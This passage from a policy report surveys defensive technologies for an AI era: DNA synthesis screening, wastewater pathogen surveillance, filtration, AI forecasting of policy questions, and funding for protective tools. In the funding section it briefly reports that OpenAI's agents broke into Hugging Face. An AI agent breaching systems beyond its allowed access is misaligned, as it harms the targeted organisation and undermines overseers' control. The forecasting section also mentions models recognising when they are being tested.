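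The remaining 3% could matter, but the variants were computer predictions, so it isn't clear how many would have worked as real proteins. No one is known to have exploited the gap before the repair. In a harder follow-up test with shorter stretches of DNA, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* found that two of four patched tools did well without further changes and upgrades improved the other two. The paper still calls for new methods, on the expectation that AI design will keep improving.

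*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening DNA by its likely function instead of its resemblance to known threats. A specialized biological model could do this, so the task would still be narrow, but the model's predictions would be harder to check than a match to a known sequence.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 10 of every million orders are dangerous, and a tool catches 97% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. For every million orders, it will catch nearly all 10 dangerous ones and also flag about 20,000 harmless ones. Better software would reduce the work of reviewing them, and a general model could handle the easy cases, but a supplier with enough staff could manage without either.

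Screening software works only if DNA suppliers use it. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and use screening software that NIST has tested. Machines that print DNA in a laboratory must not run any job that the software hasn't authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

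The screening requirement doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend it to every supplier, and two bipartisan bills could be the basis for this. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in favor of mandatory screening, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). At this stage, gaps in the law limit protection at least as much as the software does.

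Screening also can't stop an attacker who obtains a pathogen some other way. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report on the new policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help whether an epidemic was natural or deliberate.

### Detecting an outbreak

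Most laboratory tests for disease look for a particular pathogen. A PCR test, for example, uses small probes that stick only to genetic material its designers chose in advance, so it can miss a new virus entirely. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample. A wastewater program works roughly like this:

1. Staff at a treatment plant collect sewage, which contains traces of viruses from everyone connected to the system.
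2. A laboratory breaks the genetic material into short fragments and reads their sequences. Each fragment it reads is called a read.
3. Software matches the reads against databases of known organisms. It raises an alert if it finds a dangerous pathogen, or a read with signs of genetic engineering.
4. Experts examine the alerts and notify health officials if one looks serious.

The largest public dataset of this kind comes from CASPER, a pilot network in the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. The network produced 1.2 trillion pairs of reads in two years. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, one of its founding partners, puts the price of sequencing at under $1,000 per billion pairs. At that price, sequencing the whole dataset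 would cost at most about $1.2 million, not counting staff, transport and other laboratory work.

CASPER can be very sensitive. SecureBio (2026), the nonprofit that runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, reports that the network once detected a single case of measles among more than a million people, but cautions that nobody knows how many other cases it missed. The software has also flagged an engineered virus, which turned out to be a harmless product of vaccine research at one of the sites, according to the observatory's *CASPER*.

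One lucky detection is little evidence of what a dependable system would cost. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated that cost from earlier sequencing studies. They counted a virus as detected once the laboratory had 100 reads from it. In the most favorable study, when 1% of people caught the Covid virus in a week, about one read in 4 million came from the virus, so getting 100 of its reads would take roughly 400 million reads in total. In the least favorable study, the virus's share of reads was more than 600 times smaller. The table shows the resulting cost per site per year.

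| Type of virus | Detected before 1% of people are infected | Detected before 0.01% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, which spreads through feces | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like the Covid virus | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the Covid virus, with probes that concentrate it first | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

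In a city of a million, 0.01% is 100 people and 1% is 10,000. The method in the last row is much cheaper because the laboratory knows which viruses to concentrate, but this may make the method less sensitive to an unexpected virus. The wide ranges come largely from differences in sewers and laboratory methods, and no AI model can remove those differences by analyzing the data better.

IFP, a think tank, proposes that the US government spend up to $100 million a year on a national system for detecting pathogens. The plan includes $44 million to test nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports. Based on simulations, IFP expects this testing would detect a new respiratory pathogen before it infected 0.015% of air travelers.

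An alert also has to arrive in time. SecureBio usually takes about 14 days to go from a sample to a usable result, and its fastest time as of March 2026 was seven days. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to reduce the time to three days. If infections doubled every four days, an alert that came 11 days sooner would arrive when there were less than a sixth as many infections.

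SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better data handling rather than new research. It could already process more samples, but the consumables cost too much. AI has helped most with reviewing alerts. SecureBio now gives general models the suspicious reads, a tool for searching genetic databases and clear instructions, and they handle the obvious cases, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%. These confined general models do a job that experts did before, so they make the system cheaper to expand, but detection doesn't depend on them.

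RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* compared environmental sampling, such as wastewater testing, with wearable sensors and monitoring patients' symptoms. Environmental sampling detected pathogens fastest in its models, but this advantage disappeared when a disease spread very easily or caused obvious symptoms. Environmental sampling is most useful against a virus that infects many people before they feel ill, the kind of threat that most worries the Nucleic Acid Observatory.

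### Designing vaccines and drugs

According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, researchers have used specialized AI to design proteins that bind to influenza and to the Covid virus, and these proteins might lead to treatments.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by James Collins, used generative models to design new antibiotics. In mice, one compound worked against drug-resistant gonorrhea and another against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Neither had yet been tested in people. The models were narrow, and chemists chose which designs to make.

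James Zou's team at Stanford University had general models act as a group of scientists, with a person giving occasional guidance. The models chose several specialized tools, including AlphaFold, and used them to modify four known nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The team made 92 of the designs. Two bound better to newer variants of the Covid virus and still bound to the original. These were laboratory binding tests, so they didn't show that either nanobody would protect an animal or a patient.

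In the Stanford project, general models planned the work and narrow tools did the biological calculations. Human specialists could have done the planning, but a general model could save time if specialists were scarce during an emergency.

Design is often a small part of the delay in getting a vaccine, however. Chinese scientists released the genome of the Covid virus on January 11, 2020, and Moderna had settled on a vaccine sequence two days later. American regulators authorized the vaccine 342 days after the genome's release, on December 18. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Moderna could work so quickly because researchers had studied related viruses for years, so AI might save much more time against an unfamiliar pathogen. Even then, somebody would have to manufacture the vaccine, test it on volunteers and wait to see whether it protected them.

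Attackers can also use the same models. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that software able to design useful proteins could also design harmful ones. Confident claims about these models can quickly go out of date. In April 2025, the US National Academies said that AI tools couldn't design a virus from scratch. By September, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-enabled threats, researchers had published working virus genomes that an AI had generated. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and they resemble a natural virus closely enough for current screening to recognize them.

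A narrow biological design model can be dangerous without planning or acting on its own, because a person can supply the intention and do the laboratory work. A ban on general agents would leave this risk in place, and a strategy that promotes specialized biological tools could increase it.

Developers can reduce the risk somewhat by marking the proteins their models design. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that adds a hidden mark to AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. DNA suppliers could use the mark to tell where a design came from, which would help them trust orders from cooperative customers. But a missing mark wouldn't prove that a design was natural, since other developers' models may not add one.

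### Blocking transmission

Respirators, air filters and far-ultraviolet lamps work without AI and without anyone first identifying the pathogen. The fibers in a respirator or filter trap particles according to their size, movement and electric charge, whatever genes the particles carry. Far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, damages the proteins and genetic material of airborne microbes. It barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin, so people can stay in the room if the lamps stay within exposure limits. The lamps produce some ozone, and researchers want more evidence on long-term exposure.

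The benefit of filtration is easy to estimate. If an infected person releases virus at a steady rate and the air mixes well, the concentration settles at

*E* ÷ (*V* × *λ*),

where *E* is the amount of virus released per hour, *V* is the volume of the room and *λ* is the number of times per hour that ventilation or filters replace all its air with clean air. A room with two air changes an hour that gains six more from filters will have a quarter of the virus. Vitalik Buterin guessed at the same factor of 4 for cleaner air.

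A fourfold improvement in some rooms doesn't reduce an epidemic fourfold, though. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and half of those infections happen in places with filters. The average falls to

3 × (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.9,

so the disease still spreads. Perfect filters in the same places would only bring it down to 1.5. If ordinary filters covered the places where 90% of infections happen, the average would be just under 1 and the outbreak would shrink. Better coverage would therefore achieve more than better equipment, and homes are the hardest places to cover.

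Respirators protect people wherever they go, which makes them especially valuable for those who must keep working in an emergency, such as nurses and power-plant operators. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales by 90%. The table gives rough costs for buying equipment on a large scale. It uses round numbers for the assumed quantities and prices, and leaves out installation, electricity and replacement parts.

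| Measure | Purchase | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | One for each of 50 million essential workers | $30 | $1.5 billion |
| Air filters | Three in each of 1 million classrooms | $200 | $600 million |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Two in each of 1 million busy rooms | $1,000 | $2 billion |

These are large sums next to IFP's $100 million a year for surveillance, but much of the equipment would last for years, and filters would also reduce colds and flu in the meantime. The main limits are that none of the three stops a disease that spreads through food, water or insects, and that stockpiled respirators protect people only if they are delivered and people are willing to wear them.

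### What general models could add

The breadth argument for a general defender has some force in biology, because early signs of an attack may be scattered. Suppose officials think there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way in a certain city. Then they learn of a suspicious DNA order, an unusual genetic sequence in the wastewater and a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. If each sign is 20 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, any one alone raises the chance only to about 1 in 5,000. All three together raise it to about 7%, provided they are independent.

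An ordinary program can do that calculation, but someone must first notice that the three reports belong together and judge how unusual each one is. A general model that could read all of them might do so sooner than officials in three agencies. The Belfer Center recommends one version of this, a central AI system that would look across DNA orders for patterns no single supplier can see. For wastewater, IFP imagines a system in which one specialized model picks out unusual sequencing reads, another predicts the shape of the proteins they encode, and a general agent investigates the results before a person makes the decision.

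General models could also help plan a response, for instance by working out which hospitals will run short of oxygen or where to send the first vaccines. Defenders may need these models, because without them they would have less expertise available than attackers who use them. In a letter to the White House, US senator Ossoff (2026) quotes a warning from researchers and AI executives that lack of knowledge, which has kept would-be attackers from biological weapons, may soon be much less of an obstacle. SecureBio says leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested, each in their own specialty.

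People who doubt that more capable AI is the answer can point to what holds defense back today: suppliers have no legal duty to screen, SecureBio lacks money for consumables, and vaccines have to go through trials. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) adds that detection systems may become expensive data generators unless health departments, while the technology is still being built, prepare staff and procedures for acting on alerts. A general model can draft those procedures, but only an official with legal authority can close a school or order a quarantine.

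This reply is strongest for the next few years. If general models learned to run laboratories and factories, they could speed up manufacturing too, and perhaps allow smaller or faster trials. Attackers might gain from the same advances, and they don't have to wait for regulatory approval. Respirators and filters are useful either way, since even a more capable AI can't easily design a virus that passes through a good filter, although it might choose a disease that doesn't spread through the air.

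Most uses of general models described here also involve confined models. A model can sort wastewater alerts or compare reports from several agencies without controlling a laboratory or contacting anyone, while people decide what to do. Biological defense today is a stronger reason to have capable general models than to let agents act on their own. A society without capable general models or autonomous agents could still screen DNA, sequence sewage and clean its air, but it would need many more experts to interpret the results.

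## Forecasting and analysis tools for decisions about AI

Decisions about AI depend on judging dangers that haven't appeared yet, just as officials have to order respirators before an outbreak. A government may need to know how soon a company could automate its own research, or whether a licensing law would make an accident less likely. By late 2026, AI systems could forecast about as well as skilled people on the questions in public tournaments. But most of those questions are easier to answer, and much easier to score, than the ones that matter for AI policy.

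### How an AI forecaster works

Suppose a minister asks whether a Chinese company will release a downloadable model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 by June 2027. A typical AI forecaster works in four steps:

1. Gather evidence: a language model splits the question into smaller ones, searches the news for each, and discards anything old or irrelevant.
2. Estimate: a model reads what is left and gives a probability.
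3. Combine: several models, or several runs of one model, make separate estimates, and the system takes the median or has another model weigh their reasoning.
4. Correct for bias: the developers compare past forecasts with what happened and adjust new ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that follows the first three steps. For the second step, Metaculus, a forecasting website, has its own bots write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells them that good forecasters favor the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

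If events that a system rates at 80% happen only 70% of the time, its developers can correct this by raising the odds in every forecast to the power 0.6. An 80% forecast has odds of 4 to 1, which become about 2.3 to 1, or 70%. The same rule lowers 95% forecasts to 85%, which makes them worse if they were already accurate.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

(*f* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>,

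where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score also shows why combining estimates helps. If two forecasters say 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a three-month tournament in which twelve language models together did about as well as a crowd of 925 people.

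### Tests against skilled people

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions concern figures such as interest rates and stock prices. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and more often involve one-off events.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model in the institute's sample had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later overall scores on the benchmark's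 100-point index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. Even the highest of these scores is closer to 50 than to 100.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, however, and the AI systems are answering different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026. The human score on market questions also comes from a small sample. *The copier line* notes that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much in total as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight.

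Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial interest in doubting AI, but some of its objections are sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters had little time and didn't work in teams, which usually do better than individuals. It also cites the institute's finding that some models copy market prices when they can see them. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying can produce a good score, but it can't help a minister whose question has no market.

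Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

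| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still had an advantage, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. With all 274, it scored −12.08, because weak forecasters can drag down a combined estimate.

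Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places on August 20, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is equal to the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so his caution goes against his commercial interest.

### General models with added structure

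The leading forecasters usually come from specialized companies, but they are built around general models. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament for bots, ran several news and search services in parallel and passed the results to commercial language models. The company Torchcast combines commercial models with models it trained itself. Even *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which studies how to train an AI specifically to forecast, uses language models.

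The added structure seems to help. Metaculus's own bots each use one model, one news service and a standard prompt. One of them won in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems, so much of their advantage may be temporary.

These tools are therefore confined general models, and governments could use them without also using general agents. A strictly narrow statistical program might predict an exchange rate well, but it couldn't read a draft treaty and estimate the chance that China would sign it.

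### Why policy questions are harder

A forecast for 2036 can't be scored until 2036, when developers will probably have replaced the system that made it, whereas a tournament question about this quarter's car deliveries will soon have an answer. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

Many decisions about AI also concern events that are rare or have never happened. If an event's true probability is *p*, a forecaster who says *f* can expect a Brier score of

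*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

Only the second term depends on the forecast. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion accident. It is worth buying if the chance of the accident is more than 1%. If the true chance is 2% and the forecast is 0.2%, the government will wrongly reject the safeguard, but the error adds only 0.0003 to the expected score. Forecasting 60% for an election result whose true chance is 70% adds 0.01, about 30 times as much. A system could therefore score very well in forecasting tournaments even if its forecasts of disasters were dangerously wrong.

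Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a company hears that thieves have a 40% chance of stealing its model and improves its security, the theft may never happen. The forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.16, much worse than a 5% forecast would have received, even though the 40% forecast was more useful. Scoring only questions whose outcomes forecasts can't influence avoids this problem, but few important policy questions are like that.

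Someone also has to think of the questions to forecast. In trial runs, Good Judgment found that AI wrote ambiguous questions, assumed data existed when it did not, and missed the political context. A laboratory could accurately forecast when its model will be able to write malware but never ask when the model will learn to recognize that it is being tested.

### Predicting what a policy would do

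Policymakers usually want to compare what would happen under different decisions, which means asking conditional questions. Alexander says AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he consulted expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

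Even an accurate conditional forecast can be misleading. Suppose AI development is equally likely to be on a dangerous path or a mild one, and that Congress is more likely to pass a safety law if the path looks dangerous.

| | Dangerous path | Mild path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 10% | 1% |

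The law halves the risk of an accident on either path. But an accident follows in 8.7% of cases when Congress passes the law and only 7.5% when it doesn't, because the law passes mostly in dangerous times. Someone who compared only those two forecasts would conclude that the law causes accidents.

A forecaster can avoid this mistake by making a separate estimate for each path. Real policies may require many such distinctions. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to estimate but feasible for software, provided somebody has identified the right factors. Nobody has shown how well the method works. The institute plans to study it with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

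### The November 2026 revisions

AI progress has been especially hard to predict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

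In a survey that opened in April 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, although the result was still awaiting formal validation in October.

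The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote "AI 2027", specializes in such predictions, but its dates have also moved a lot. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date for transformative AI of 2028 in April 2025 and about 2030 by that November. His forecasts then began to move earlier. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

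Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) substantially revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed its development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive August forecast, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

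Later that month, experts said that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

Good forecasters should change their minds when they get important new evidence, and the occurrence of a single event given a 4% chance doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. METR also considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, so the new dates could be wrong too. The revision came largely from information about work inside one company, which an AI forecaster that read only public news might also have missed. Governments may therefore gain more from making companies report how much AI speeds up their research than from buying better forecasts.

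The change in forecasts matters for policy. If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act in December 2026, most of its measures would have started in mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, after the measures would have started. The whole group now considers a date before that start likely.

### Scenarios, evidence and negotiation

A probability alone often isn't enough to guide a decision. De Neufville argues that leaders also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An AI forecaster can explain its reasoning, and a minister can change an assumption and ask again. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts from three AI companies next to those of human experts and includes the AI systems' reasons, so readers can look for the source of a disagreement.

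The research behind a forecast may be useful even if the final number isn't. De Neufville says a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. A similar system could summarize hundreds of safety evaluations for a regulator, though someone would need to check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

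Scenario planning is harder to delegate to AI because, as Harford points out, much of its value comes from bringing experts and decision makers together to think through possible futures. Officials who only read an AI's scenarios miss that practice. They could instead have AI play a rival government or raise dangers they had overlooked, then work out a response themselves.

Negotiation software, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to develop sooner, could help two governments reach an agreement. Suppose one would accept inspections of its data centers in return for a higher limit on training runs, and the other would accept that trade, but neither wants to reveal its priorities first. A program that received both governments' priorities in confidence could suggest the deal. Both would have to trust the program with their secrets, and they would still need a way to verify compliance.

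### Forecasts that leaders trust too much or ignore

A good record on easy questions could make officials trust a system on hard ones. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the design of an AI assistant affects whether people evaluate its advice critically or just accept it. Officials could reduce this risk by writing down their own estimate before they see the AI's, then explaining any large difference. They would also keep some of the benefit of making their own forecasts. Harford cites research by psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization.

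People could also manipulate forecasts. Someone could plant false news where a forecaster will find it, or place bets to move a market price that the forecaster copies. The company that supplies the model may have an interest in the answer, such as when a regulator asks how dangerous its next product will be. Using models from several companies helps, as long as they don't all draw on the same false reports. Public scores help less than they seem to, because a model that is unbiased on questions that resolve next month could still be biased on those that resolve in ten years.

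Accurate forecasts can still go unused. More than a decade ago, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the tournaments in which Tetlock's team identified superforecasters. Good Judgment now offers their forecasts to governments, but Alexander says it is still hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. He expects faster adoption among AI safety funders, many of whom already value forecasting.

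A laboratory could make its forecasts harder to ignore by committing in advance to act on them. For example, it could promise to pause training if three independent forecasters put the chance of a serious loss of control above 1%. Breaking that promise would be embarrassing, but managers who wanted to avoid a pause could choose optimistic forecasters or define "serious" so narrowly that the estimate never exceeded 1%.

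## Who pays for protective tools and who adopts them

A hospital may have nobody to install a software fix, even when the fix is available and the hospital knows attacks are coming. American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025). If downloadable models catch up with the best flaw-finding systems in about ten months, attackers could have around six months to exploit a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed on the first day.

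### Why too few people buy protection

Someone who pays for a protective tool often receives only a small part of the benefit. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used open-source code in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent mistakes in handling memory. IFP expects this to cost about $100 million and save about $2 billion. If 10,000 companies shared the savings equally, each would save $200,000, so none would pay for the whole project alone, even though the total savings would be 20 times the cost. Attackers don't face this problem, because one who finds a flaw in the same code can keep the whole ransom.

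IFP's savings figure looks generous. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that each repair costs $3,000. The average flaw then costs

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000,

so saving $2 billion means preventing about 74,000 flaws, nearly 80% of all those VulnCheck counted in 2026 up to early November. But even a tenth of the savings would be twice the cost.

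Successful protection is also hard to see. Suppose a water utility has a 5% chance of a serious attack each year, and a tool halves that chance. Over ten years, 78% of utilities with the tool would have no serious attack, compared with 60% of those without it. A manager who has gone ten years without a serious attack can't tell whether the tool did anything. A regulator or an insurer could find out by comparing hundreds of utilities.

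The organizations most exposed to attack often have the least to spend. Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time for cyber defense, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Many depend on one administrator or a small team. IFP says security startups give them little attention because they are poor and scattered, whereas a large corporation may buy thousands of licenses at once. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that all these organizations use.

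Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to fill some of the gaps, since investors are already putting a lot of money into AI products. But they take this investment as a sign that many good opportunities remain, so extra money or staff should speed up almost any application. The neglected products that funders could speed up most are those that earn little, are hard to imagine, or are held back by something other than AI capabilities. For example, banks will pay for fraud detection today, but software for inspecting another country's data centers has few possible customers, and they may not want it until they have signed a treaty.

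### Money promised and money paid

Funders have promised billions of dollars since 2025 but paid out much less, and some of the promises are for services rather than cash. The largest promises come from OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted that the foundation had set no timetable for its main commitment. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), gives separate figures for grants the foundation has approved and grants it has paid. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the company's own offer, which includes access to its models, training and technical help.

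Other funders have more specific aims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, whose launch Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. According to the UK government, the project initially offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing credits of up to £5 million. The AI for Math Fund supports tools that help mathematicians construct proofs. The University of Cambridge reported the fund's first awards, and Renaissance Philanthropy, which manages the fund, has since offered more. The foundation Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

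| Funder | Promised | Awarded or paid | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and AI resilience (2025) | $1 billion approved across all programs in the eight months to December 2026, with several hundred million paid | The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 凤凰网 |
| OpenAI | $1 billion in subsidized access and support (September 2026) | OpenAI aims for defenders to use it within six months | OpenAI |
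| UK Alignment Project | £15 million (2025), raised to £27 million (February 2026), including £5.6 million from OpenAI | First 60 grants, in eight countries | Transformer, UK government |
| AI for Math Fund | Another $13 million, with applications due by March 30, 2026 | $18 million in the first round | Renaissance Philanthropy, University of Cambridge |
| Coefficient Giving | | $36 million grant to Redwood Research | Stan |

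Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money goes to protection. It gave about $41 million in 2025 (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026), of which $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026), but this covers disease research and the effects of AI on jobs as well as AI resilience.

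The OpenAI Foundation says the resilience program covers biosecurity and the safety of AI models. SecureBio's $17.2 million grant for faster outbreak detection is a clear example of spending on a protective tool.

General AI can attract far more money. The foundation's stake of about 26% in OpenAI was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, which implies a value of about $540 billion for the whole company. All the grants the foundation approved in those eight months come to less than 0.2% of that value, though a company's value isn't the same as its annual spending.

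Much of the money for protection also depends on the success of general AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. That figure covers all causes, not just AI safety. Stan points out that relying on this wealth ties independent scrutiny of AI companies to their market value. A ban like the one Aguirre wants could therefore shrink the fortunes that might pay for his tools, leaving governments to provide more of the money.

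IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects proposals for government projects that industry has too little reason to fund. Its Patchlight proposal would cost $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion to find and repair flaws in open-source code and $1 billion for tools that help infrastructure staff. IFP also wants AI companies to supply at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap access to their models for five years. It notes that this would cost the companies much less than that, because they sell their models at a profit. OpenAI's promise of $1 billion may also cost it less than the stated amount.

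### How long memory-safe code has taken

Rust shows how slowly a protective tool can spread after it works. C, the language it often replaces, dates from the early 1970s and lets programmers make mistakes such as the missing length check in the hospital's image viewer. IFP cites estimates that such mistakes account for around 70% of the security flaws in C and its successor C++. Rust's compiler rejects most of them before the program runs. The first stable version of Rust came out in 2015.

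Google had a strong reason to use Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The company develops Android, employs the programmers, and suffers when criminals break into Android phones. Over six years, memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's security flaws, according to IFP. DARPA's Wallach (2026) says Google spent several years rewriting sensitive parts of Android in Rust, and that some memory flaws remain.

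Open-source projects have moved more slowly. In June 2024, government agencies from several countries found memory-unsafe code in 52% of 172 critical projects (Hurley, 2024). A month later, DARPA (2024) described TRACTOR, a program to automate translation from C to Rust. DARPA saw the scale of the rewriting as the main difficulty, since people already knew that safer languages worked. By July 2025, a university team was developing translations that engineers could formally verify, according to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). In 2026, Wallach said the standard advice was still to rewrite programs a piece at a time.

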